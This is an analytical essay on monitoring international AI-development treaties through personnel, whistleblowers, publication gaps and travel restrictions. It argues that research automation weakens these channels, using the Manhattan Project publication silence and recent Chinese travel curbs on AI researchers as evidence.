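# Monitoring AI treaties through people when AI systems do the research

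## What personnel-based monitoring is and how automation could weaken it

Personnel-based monitoring means checking compliance with an agreement by tracking people, interviewing them, recruiting them as sources or receiving their reports. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have long used it in arms control, and in recent years several groups of researchers have proposed it for international agreements that would limit artificial intelligence (AI) development. The proposals assume that building an advanced AI system takes many skilled people, and that secrets shared by many people tend to leak. AI systems now do part of the research. If they come to do most of it, a government might run a forbidden project with a small staff, leaving foreign inspectors few people to watch, question or hear from.

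### Why an agreement would need checking

Governments might want to limit AI because more capable systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, or because people could lose control of the systems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that such dangers can lead even rival powers to cooperate, as happened in the Cold War. They also explain why a promise would not be enough. If a poorly secured AI system would help terrorists obtain such weapons, a state that secures its own systems still faces the danger from everyone else's, and it has weakened its own industry. States may therefore sign an agreement only if they can verify one another's compliance. The verifier is the state or body that checks compliance, and the inspected party is the state or organisation being checked.

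The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, illustrates what there would be to check. It limits compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI models. Training produces a model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine what the model can do. Weights are files, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster.

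The draft also forbids some research, because a cap on compute would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit three years into the treaty would match one that needed 27 times the limit at the start. Restricted research is whatever research an agreement forbids. Because ideas are harder to count than chips, the draft provides for monitoring this part of the treaty through people, with interviews with researchers, tracking of where they work, auditors inside selected organisations and asylum for whistleblowers. The draft is still a proposal, and its drafters say the political will for it does not exist.

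### Declared organisations and covert projects

A verifier has two jobs, which differ greatly in difficulty. One is to monitor declared organisations, meaning known laboratories and companies that have accepted monitoring. For each of these, the verifier has an address, a list of staff and an account of what the chips are doing, and it must find out whether the account is true. The other job is to find covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from the verifier in breach of the agreement, or to satisfy itself that there are none.

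*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that a state can give a credible account of what a particular team has done but can hardly demonstrate that no team anywhere on its territory is doing a certain kind of work. The paper's partial remedy is to track a finite resource, such as compute. If a verifier can trace most of a country's compute to permitted uses, only the remainder is available for anything else.

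Restricted research may need only the few chips that a treaty leaves unmonitored. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The draft treaty lets owners keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster equivalent to eight H100s. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so somebody has to test them at scale, which is easier to notice. But a good deal of restricted research could still go on without chip inspectors detecting it.

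Human sources matter more for monitoring covert projects than declared organisations. In his catalogue of 28 possible mechanisms, Scher prefers automated checks for declared organisations, such as software that reviews a company's code for forbidden methods. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective for covert projects.

### The three personnel layers

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify rules on AI. They call these layers because each should catch some of what the others miss. Three depend on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things such as power use. The other three depend mainly on people.

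A whistleblower programme gives employees a safe way, and a reason, to report a violation. In the version Baker and colleagues outline, staff could read some of their employer's claims to the verifier in confidence, so that they could recognise false ones. They would also regularly meet the verifier's representatives in person, because a government trying to hide a violation could block access to a telephone line or website. Anonymity and financial rewards would encourage them to report.

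Interviewees can reveal more than they intend. Employees who agree on a false story beforehand still have to tell it convincingly and consistently. Interviewers would keep to a narrow range of agreed questions to protect legitimate secrets. Reliable lie detection would make interviews much stronger, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

National intelligence includes human agents, intercepted communications and intrusion into computer networks. It does not need the inspected party's cooperation, whereas the most useful features of a whistleblower programme do. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. States with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger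 ones. Under an agreement between the United States and China, for example, a third country might trust each to watch the other, since each would have a strong incentive to do so.

According to Baker and colleagues, these methods work because large groups of people find it hard to collude without disclosures or leaks. To show that AI development involves large groups, they counted the contributors named in developers' papers on well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers defined "contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out people who could report certain violations, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres. Hundreds of people per project seems a fair indication of scale, though these were all publicly announced projects.

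The personnel layers are fairly cheap and simple, they have precedents, and states could use them at short notice. By contrast, a determined state could probably get round the equipment-based layers until engineers solve a long list of technical problems. People can also protect the equipment. A state that wanted to defeat a chip's security features might have to alter the chip's design. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing said that many people in a company would normally know of such a change, which has to pass several rounds of approval.

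Nobody knows how reliable these methods are. Baker and colleagues list "unclear effectiveness" as a disadvantage of all three, which is in some tension with their claim that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance alone. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected. A violator could defeat both by confining the project to a small, carefully vetted group and keeping its members under surveillance. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that personnel methods would probably fail against small-scale use of a powerful model, because so few people need to take part.

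Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) had identified the same escape route a year earlier in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They classed whistleblowers under national technical means, a treaty term for intelligence a state can collect itself without the other side's permission. They classed interviews under inspections of AI developers, which require permission. They named two ways to evade detection by whistleblowers, which were secrecy measures and a smaller organisation.

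### A more sceptical account

Harack and colleagues divide the subject differently, into three roles that people can play in verification. People can be the object of controls, as when a state commits to managing its researchers in a certain way and employing no others. They can also be sources of information, through interviews and whistleblowing, or they can be inspectors. Harack and colleagues treat national intelligence separately, as a supporting method that a state carries out alone.

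They have little faith in controls on personnel. A state can describe in detail how it manages its researchers without mentioning the loyalty tests and threats it subjects them to. They trust inspectors more, at least to walk through a data centre and compare the equipment with the declaration, and the usefulness of inspectors does not depend on how many researchers work there.

Harack and colleagues consider a whistleblower scheme designed to be about as favourable as possible. Each member of a designated group travels regularly to a neutral facility and answers yes or no on whether the inspected party is complying, and the verifier sees only the combined result. The inspected party can still hide the violation from everyone in the group, choose loyal people for it, or privately threaten their families. Harack and colleagues conclude that such schemes can help in fairly open settings, such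 as academic research in open societies, but assume they will not work for militaries or secret government projects.

That assumption matters because a treaty partner would fear a secret government project most. The two accounts agree on how a violator would escape detection but differ on how often it would succeed. Baker and colleagues argue that a violator who needs hundreds of accomplices would find it hard to select only loyal ones. Harack and colleagues stress a state's power over its employees. Neither account gives a measured success rate. If Baker and colleagues are right that needing many people makes a violation harder to hide, personnel-based monitoring is especially vulnerable to anything that reduces the number of people needed.

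### The erosion argument

AI systems that do AI research would do just that. The case against personnel-based monitoring can be put in five steps.

1. Covert AI research has needed many people with rare skills.
2. Research automation, in which AI systems take over tasks that people did before, reduces how many people a project needs.
3. Know-how moves from people into model weights.
4. The people who remain are fewer and better vetted, and may know less about the project as a whole.
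5. Each human channel therefore yields less.

If frontier research needs many people with rare skills, that helps the verifier in two ways, and automation affects both. First, it limits how many people the verifier must watch. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. Second, it sets a minimum size for a covert project. Once AI systems supply the skill, a project needs fewer experts, and a government with none of its own might still be able to run one, so the verifier has more possible violators to consider.

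Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could reduce the number of people needed to develop and deploy AI, and so make personnel-based verification less effective. They do not estimate how large this effect would be. They add that some people might stay on as leaders, data-centre staff or overseers even if AI systems did all the engineering. Harack and colleagues note in passing that people now do or guide the work behind all the main inputs to AI, and expect this work to become increasingly automated.

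Scher goes further, writing that most AI research requires both human experts and compute until models become sufficiently capable at it, after which "only compute is needed". Elsewhere in the same paper, he says a violator would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. The weights matter because a government without them would have to steal them or train its own model, and both involve people. Once it had the weights, it could copy the equivalent of a research staff from one machine to another, and Scher notes that AI systems are considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

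Governments have always been able to keep a secret programme small and vet its members, but until now a research project with a tenth of the staff has usually got less done. Automation would reduce that loss, so a government could use a smaller organisation, which Wasil and colleagues listed as a way to evade monitoring, and still run a serious project. Loyal staff would also be easier to find, because a security service can be much choosier when it needs ten trustworthy people than when it needs five hundred.

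Automation would weaken some channels more than others. Whistleblower programmes would have fewer potential sources, and some of the remaining staff, such as cooling technicians, may have nothing to report. Interviews would be much less able to expose contradictions, because 100 interviewees form 4,950 pairs whose accounts might conflict, while 10 form only 45. Intelligence agencies would have fewer people to recruit, but they could still intercept communications and break into computers, so the argument applies to only part of intelligence gathering.

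The likelihood ratio can show how much less a monitoring channel reveals. It is how many times more probable a signal is if a covert project exists than if none does. In an invented example, a verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a covert project. The probability that an insider will report one within the year is 30 per cent if the project exists, and the probability of a false report is 3 per cent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, and a report should raise the verifier's estimate from 5 to about 34 per cent. If automation cuts the chance of a true report to 6 per cent and false reports stay as common as before, the ratio drops to 2 and a report raises the estimate only to about 10 per cent.

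A year without a report also becomes weaker evidence of compliance. In the original case, it would have lowered the estimate from 5 to 3.7 per cent, but after automation it lowers the estimate only to just under 4.9 per cent. If false reports became rarer in the same proportion as true ones, a report would be as strong a piece of evidence as before, but a year without one would still barely change the estimate. For a treaty partner seeking reassurance, the weaker evidence from years without reports is the more serious loss, because most years have none.

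The layers of monitoring may also fail together. Harack and colleagues point out that the chances of evading independent checks multiply, so a violator with a 20 per cent chance of evading one and a 5 per cent chance of evading another has a 1 per cent chance of evading both. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and human agents all draw on the same workforce. A state that reduced a project to a dozen loyal people would weaken all three at once, and multiplying their separate failure rates would overstate the chance of detecting a violation.

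Scher wrote in June 2026 that AI companies were trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, but that people were still important to it. He expected this to change substantially within several years, and thought that by the time an agreement came into force, AI systems would probably be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it. The draft treaty of 2025 was meant to stop AI development before that happened. If an agreement succeeded in this, researchers would still be necessary, and monitoring through them would remain useful as long as nobody built or stole a model that could replace them.

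## Missing scientists and publication silences as signs of a secret programme

Researchers publish papers, speak at conferences and change employers, and a foreign analyst can follow much of this without an inspector or an informant. If a group of them suddenly disappears from public view, one explanation is that a government has put them to work on something secret. In the best-known case, during the Second World War, a young Soviet physicist noticed a gap in American journals and concluded that the United States had a secret nuclear project.

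### How American physicists stopped publishing

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. If each fission released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction would follow and a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wanted his colleagues to keep such results from Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened from letters, telegrams and interviews.

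In the spring of 1939, Szilard's circle proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused because it doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and if others published first, it might lose the money it needed to develop industrial nuclear power. In April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

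When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and on anything else remotely military. American physicists kept publishing, and a review by Louis Turner of Princeton in January 1940 cited nearly a hundred papers on fission from the year since its discovery.

The American silence began with a few individuals. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion that he withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but agreed when a senior colleague asked. Turner held back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described,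 and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already working on a remedy. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal for a censorship committee to a meeting in April 1940. According to Weart, Breit began asking journal editors by letter around the beginning of June to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a small group. Within weeks it controlled what American journals printed on fission, with no government participation. According to APS News (2024), many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, came out in 1946.

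The censorship probably helped. Later in 1940, German scientists mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption, gave up on carbon and tried to build a reactor with deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen of which they never obtained enough. Fermi's unpublished measurement might have corrected them. But physicists could hardly hide that they had stopped publishing. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

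### Flerov's inference

Georgy Flerov was well placed to notice the silence because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them, and he could expect foreign physicists to take an interest. The bookseller Ptak quotes, at second hand, a remark credited to the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

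Flerov was already arguing for a return to nuclear research, which the Soviet Union had suspended in 1941, when he found that American journals were publishing no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb, gave this account in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

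Flerov was right about the project, but Soviet intelligence already knew about it. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's research, says that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. According to Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project"), by October 1941 Soviet intelligence had the text of one of the two reports in which the British government's Maud committee had assessed the military use of atomic energy. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports. Peierls thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself, and Dyakov and Gurevich say the fate of the original letters is still uncertain. The first Soviet government decisions came in May 1942, and serious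 work began only in the spring of 1943.

The silence could still have helped to corroborate the documents that Soviet spies obtained. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British had planted them. Anyone forging a British report was unlikely to have caused the silence in American journals as well. However, when Stalin's officials consulted scientists in 1942, they did not tell them about the intelligence, so few people could connect it with the silence.

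Flerov would have been wrong to infer a government bomb programme in 1940. The American silence began that summer, when the government's uranium committee was nearly inactive and the physicists were censoring themselves out of fear of Germany. By 1942 the government did have a programme to build a bomb, so the same silence had become a much better guide.

### Silences with no bomb behind them

According to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, German physicists had gone quiet nine months before the Americans, and Szilard and other refugees feared a Nazi bomb. They had good reason to, since Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Germany, Werner Heisenberg was working there, and German scientists had written to their War Office about uranium as early as April 1939. This showed that Germany had capable people who might be working on a bomb, but not how far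 they had got. The Germans were in fact stuck with the wrong material for a reactor.

The Allies sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind their advancing armies to find out whether Germany was building nuclear weapons. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a collection of wartime documents, suggests that the alarm faded slowly. By late 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, seemed convinced that Germany had no nuclear weapons programme. Yet on 13 March 1945 another member, the astronomer Gerard Kuiper, wrote that the Allies might still lose the war "if certain high explosives are developed in time". Kuiper did not say which explosives he meant, but *Forgotten Creators* interprets them as nuclear. If that reading is right, people with access to captured territory still disagreed less than two months before Germany surrendered, and reading journals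 from abroad could hardly have settled the matter.

The German alarm was false about the bomb, though secret research did exist. In the Soviet Union, nuclear research practically stopped in 1941 as most physicists moved to other war work. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton submitted the second half of a review of uranium fission to a Soviet journal that year, but it was not published until 1983. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have wrongly suspected a bomb project. Individual absences were even harder to interpret, because the purges that began in 1937 had sent many promising Soviet scientists to prison, and a missing physicist might have been under arrest.

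Once the Soviet project existed, its secrecy revealed little about its progress, because analysts have no change to notice when a country's scientists are always out of sight. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that the United States had very little information about the project in the late 1940s and that estimates of when it would produce a bomb varied widely. The Americans learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, from a new system for detecting nuclear explosions at long range.

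### Reading what scientists do publish

Published papers are easier to use than missing ones. According to Scher, the International Atomic Energy Agency systematically collects and analyses open scientific literature as part of its verification work. An analyst can compare the papers from a country's institutes with what the government says those institutes do, and an inspector can then ask about any subject the government has not mentioned. Newspapers can also reveal research. Soviet researchers learned how far nuclear work had advanced in the United States and Germany from a 1940 *New York Times* article, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. American press censors added atomic energy to their list of sensitive subjects only in 1943, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

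Scher thinks the agency's practice would transfer easily to AI. Some people may break a research ban openly, publishing their findings or organising events because they object to the ban on principle, and he says monitoring the literature would catch them. A covert project would publish nothing, so the verifier would still have to look for gaps in the literature.

To judge whether a gap in publication is significant, an analyst needs to know how many papers to expect. If papers appear independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none for t years is e^(−rt). A scientist who averages two papers a year has a 37 per cent chance of publishing nothing in a given six months, so that silence gives little reason for suspicion. A field that produces 100 papers a year, about as many as Turner counted, has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of an empty month. Flerov could therefore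 rule out luck, but he could not use this arithmetic to rule out a common cause such as general wartime censorship, because papers would then no longer appear independently.

### What a silence is worth

A verifier can use Bayes' rule to weigh the remaining explanations. In an invented example, a verifier watches groups of well-known AI researchers and starts with the same 5 per cent estimate as in the earlier example of insider reports, here meaning that states have drawn 5 per cent of the groups into covert projects. A group in a covert project goes silent 80 per cent of the time, while other groups go silent 10 per cent of the time for innocent reasons. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8.

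Out of 1,000 such groups, 50 are involved in covert projects, and 40 of those go silent. Of the 950 innocent groups, 95 go silent. The verifier sees 135 silent groups, 40 of which are involved in covert projects, so silence raises the estimated chance that a group is involved from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. That justifies a closer look, though most silent groups would still be innocent.

Two changes could weaken this signal, and only the second involves automation. In the first, laboratories stop publishing to protect their methods from competitors, and silence in innocent cases rises from 10 to 70 per cent. The verifier then sees 665 innocent silences and the same 40 from covert cases, so a silence raises the estimate only to about 6 per cent. In the second, laboratories publish as before, but AI systems do so much of the covert work that a government can leave its well-known scientists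 in their usual jobs. Silence in covert cases falls from 80 to 20 per cent, so only 10 of the 105 silences come from covert cases, and a silence raises the estimate only to about 10 per cent.

The verifier can also learn from a group that keeps publishing, as the last column shows.

| Case | Silent if covert | Silent if innocent | Likelihood ratio of silence | Estimate after silence | Estimate after continued publication |
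|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Commercial secrecy | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 6% | 3.4% |
| Automation | 20% | 10% | 2 | 10% | 4.5% |

In the original case, continued publication cuts the estimated probability of a secret programme from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Commercial secrecy mainly makes silence a weaker warning sign. Continued publication is still somewhat reassuring, although fewer laboratories would keep publishing. Automation weakens the warning slightly less than commercial secrecy does, but it removes nearly all the reassurance, because scientists' normal publication no longer shows that their government has no project.

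If both changes happened at once, scientists whom the government had left in their jobs would be subject to the same commercial secrecy as everyone else, so they would go silent about as often. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the estimate would stay near 5 per cent whatever the journals contained. Simply combining the 20 per cent with the 70 would be a mistake, because it would make silence a sign of innocence.

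### Commercial secrecy and the effect of a ban

In 1939, commercial interest pushed the Paris team towards publishing, since being first would help it raise money. Academic physicists also needed publications for their careers, and Szilard suggested that the American government compensate young physicists for withholding papers. Because silence could hurt funding and careers, few people chose it without a strong reason. By contrast, a company that sells access to its AI models has a motive to keep useful methods from its rivals, and it can pay its researchers well whether or not they publish.

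Disclosure by frontier AI developers is uneven. The estimate of the compute behind innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about some models. But Scher notes in 2026 that how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research is "not publicly established", although the companies presumably have good internal evidence. The rates of 10 and 70 per cent in the example are assumptions. A verifier would need to measure the real rates separately for each laboratory, preferably over several years before an agreement took effect, because a company that has never published much would not raise suspicion by publishing nothing.

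Scientists have long kept quiet because of competition, and people misread such silence in 1939 too. That January, Szilard learned of a telegram from Paris to a physicist visiting New York, saying that Joliot's experiments were secret. He assumed that Joliot was investigating neutrons from fission and hiding the results until he was ready to publish. Weart found that Joliot began his fission experiments only in late January, after the recipient had left Paris, and that the telegram's subject remains unclear. The telegram was therefore poor evidence for Szilard's belief about Joliot's work, although the belief was correct.

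An agreement could recover some of the information lost to commercial secrecy. Scher's catalogue of verification mechanisms includes registering research plans with the verifier in advance and having the verifier review papers before publication. The automated code screening he favours could report violations without revealing proprietary details. Laboratories could then hide their methods from rivals while the verifier kept a confidential record of who was working on what. The verifier would notice if someone disappeared from that record, even if laboratories published nothing.

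The harder problem is that a ban on research would itself produce silence. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level once it was illegal, as people obeyed the law and investors withdrew. If that is roughly right, at least 90 per cent of the work would stop for innocent reasons. With 90 per cent of innocent researchers silent, silence would be only 1.1 times as likely from a scientist on a covert project (a likelihood ratio of 1.1), even if such scientists always stopped publishing. The verifier would do better to ask what these people now work on. A researcher who moved from training methods to medical imaging and published on it would be easier to account for than one who stopped publishing.

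### Papers written by AI systems

Automation could also weaken the signal when a government does withdraw its scientists. Breit's committee approved papers it judged harmless, but nobody wrote others to replace the ones it blocked, and the *Physical Review* grew visibly thinner. Writing convincing substitutes would have taken time from physicists the bomb project needed. A government with capable AI systems could have them produce papers in the absent scientists' names, on permitted subjects and at the usual rate.

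Publishing papers under a missing scientist's name would be easier in AI research than in wartime physics. An experimental physicist needed equipment and materials that colleagues might know about, whereas many AI experiments need only a computer, and AI agents could run them. The results could be genuine and only the author's name false, so a reader who checked the code and reproduced the findings would find nothing wrong.

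Analysts would have to check the authors as well as the papers. They could see whether a supposed author presents the work in person, answers unexpected questions about it and has spoken recently with co-authors abroad. These checks are slower than counting publications, and some need the cooperation of the suspected state. They also wouldn't expose a secret programme if the government had left its scientists in place, since those scientists would be writing their own papers and could discuss them with anyone.

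### Conferences, code and job changes

Conference attendance is harder to fake than a paper because someone has to appear in person, but many absences have nothing to do with secret work. Peierls recalled that from 1937 the severity of Stalin's regime made personal contact with Soviet scientists virtually impossible, several years before there was a Soviet bomb project. Visa refusals and travel bans can also keep scientists away. A regular attendee who stopped coming while colleagues from the same institute still attended would deserve more attention than a whole delegation that stayed away.

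Commits, which are dated and named records of changes to software, may show within days that someone has paused their work on public code, while papers can take months to appear. However, public records omit work inside companies, and AI agents can write code under a person's account as easily as they can write papers. The code screening that Scher proposes would cover far more of the work inside a declared organisation, but it would not reach a covert project elsewhere.

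Job changes look the most promising of the three, because a project that needs particular people usually has to bring them together. In June 1942 a Soviet government commission recalled Flerov and other physicists from active military service. On 14 August 1943 an order transferred 11 scientists from the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute permanently to Moscow, where they formed Laboratory No. 2 under Igor Kurchatov, the head of the atomic project. Dyakov and Gurevich reproduce the order, which names Flerov and Kurchatov among the 11. A foreign agency that had learned of both moves would have had much stronger evidence than any gap in a journal, because a country under invasion has few ordinary reasons to pull nuclear physicists out of its army and put them in one laboratory.

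To use such evidence, a verifier would need access to employment or residence records, or a source who noticed the move. It would also need to know whose moves to watch. Kurchatov chose people he and his colleagues already knew from a small field. A government whose AI systems supplied most of the expertise could staff a project with little-known engineers, recruited one at a time from ordinary jobs.

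## State restrictions on researchers' travel and foreign contacts

A foreign official can usually speak privately with a scientist more easily at a conference abroad than in the scientist's own country, where the security service can watch them both. Many governments therefore restrict where people with sensitive knowledge may travel and whom they may meet. China has reportedly extended such restrictions to AI researchers at private companies since 2025. Under a treaty, restrictions like these would hinder interviews, recruitment and asylum, even if the government were not hiding a violation.

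### The Chinese measures

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), anyone who went anyway was to report the plan beforehand and, on returning, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that the advice also covered American allies but was not a ban.

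The next reports concerned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* relays a claim by the technology news site The Information that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of key research staff. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was behind the restrictions, and puts DeepSeek's staff at about 130.

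In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before any trip abroad. Previously, some engineers had only had to report their plans. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carried the story, says that officials were choosing people by their judged importance to the country as well as by seniority and employer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not comment. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking top engineers to hand in their passports, sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance.

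The Chinese exit-ban rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 are better documented because the government published them. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) lets officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on exporting or importing technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but Article 6 lets them withhold both if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The regulation sets no maximum length for these technology-related bans (The National Law Review, *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, 2026).

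These rules do not contain the approval requirement that Bloomberg described. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), a legal commentary, finds no new general exit-approval system in them and says that officials may not stop someone solely because of their job or employer. The underlying power also predates the rules, since China's 1985 exit and entry law required officials to refuse exit to anyone whose departure they thought would harm national security.

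It is uncertain how widely officials will use the new rules. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would find out only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

On 28 September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips. Its sources, again unnamed, said the authorities planned to add more people over time. The sources did not know whether the requirement covered the families of everyone already under restriction.

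### Why the restrictions are weak evidence of a covert project

According to the Journal's sources, Chinese officials feared that experts would disclose confidential information abroad. They also feared that another government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, which they believed had happened in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at the request of the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists technology theft and staff poaching among the reported concerns.

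The concern about poaching had a recent example in Meta's $2 billion deal to take over Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing eventually ordered Meta to undo the deal. Bloomberg's sources said the travel restrictions were not necessarily linked to that dispute.

The government's public account is milder. China's National Immigration Administration told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the published rules would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026).

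A government with a valuable AI industry and a powerful rival would have all these worries whether or not it was hiding a project. The companies named in the reports are also well known, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. So learning only that China restricts its AI researchers' travel should hardly change a verifier's estimate of whether China has a covert project.

### American limits and Cold War precedents

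The United States mostly controls technology and access to it, and its restrictions on people follow from those controls. The National Law Review explains that US export rules generally apply to contact between people when it transfers technology or technical information. The transfer does not have to cross a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country.

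American visa rules can prevent contact between researchers. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports a more recent restriction, a November rule against using advanced American AI chips remotely through data centres in other countries. That rule limits foreign researchers' access to computing power but does not restrict their contact with other researchers.

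The closest American equivalent to China's reported travel approval requirement is the set of rules for people with security clearances. A 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence requires them to report close and continuing contacts with foreigners and, in most cases, to get approval before private travel abroad. These people have agreed to do secret work, whereas the reported Chinese list includes employees of commercial firms. But if the United States required security clearances for an AI project, a Chinese verifier would face much the same obstacle.

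An unnamed expert quoted by Global Times accuses Western critics of a double standard, and the article notes that the State Department may refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. The comparison is fair for the published exit bans, but it does not address the unpublished approval list.

Both Cold War superpowers kept scientists from going abroad because of what they knew. In 1950 the United States stopped Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, from leaving for China. It let him go in 1955, and he became a leader of China's missile programme. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost access to secret work in 1968, but in 1975 the Soviet authorities still refused to let him collect the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo, saying he knew state secrets. China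 has long restricted its nuclear scientists and their families, according to Bloomberg.

Neither man was working on his government's weapons when it refused to let him travel. A verifier may therefore learn only about a person's past work from a travel restriction.

### What a verifier would lose

Foreign travel gives an intelligence officer opportunities to meet a researcher, and gives the researcher a chance to defect. Suppose that 200 people know about a covert project, that each makes two trips abroad a year, and that one trip in a hundred leads to a conversation in which the verifier learns of the project. With 400 trips, the chance of at least one such conversation in a year is 98 per cent. If the government blocks four trips in five, 80 remain and the chance falls to 55 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the percentages hold only if the trips are independent and equally risky.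 A government that kept its least trusted people at home would reduce the chance further.

Compulsory debriefings also make the remaining trips less useful. A researcher who must report every meeting may avoid foreign colleagues altogether or have to lie about a meeting that other people saw.

The restrictions may also lead some people to leave. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. Those who leave early could tell a verifier about laboratories and former colleagues, but their information would go out of date, and they would probably never have held the most sensitive jobs.

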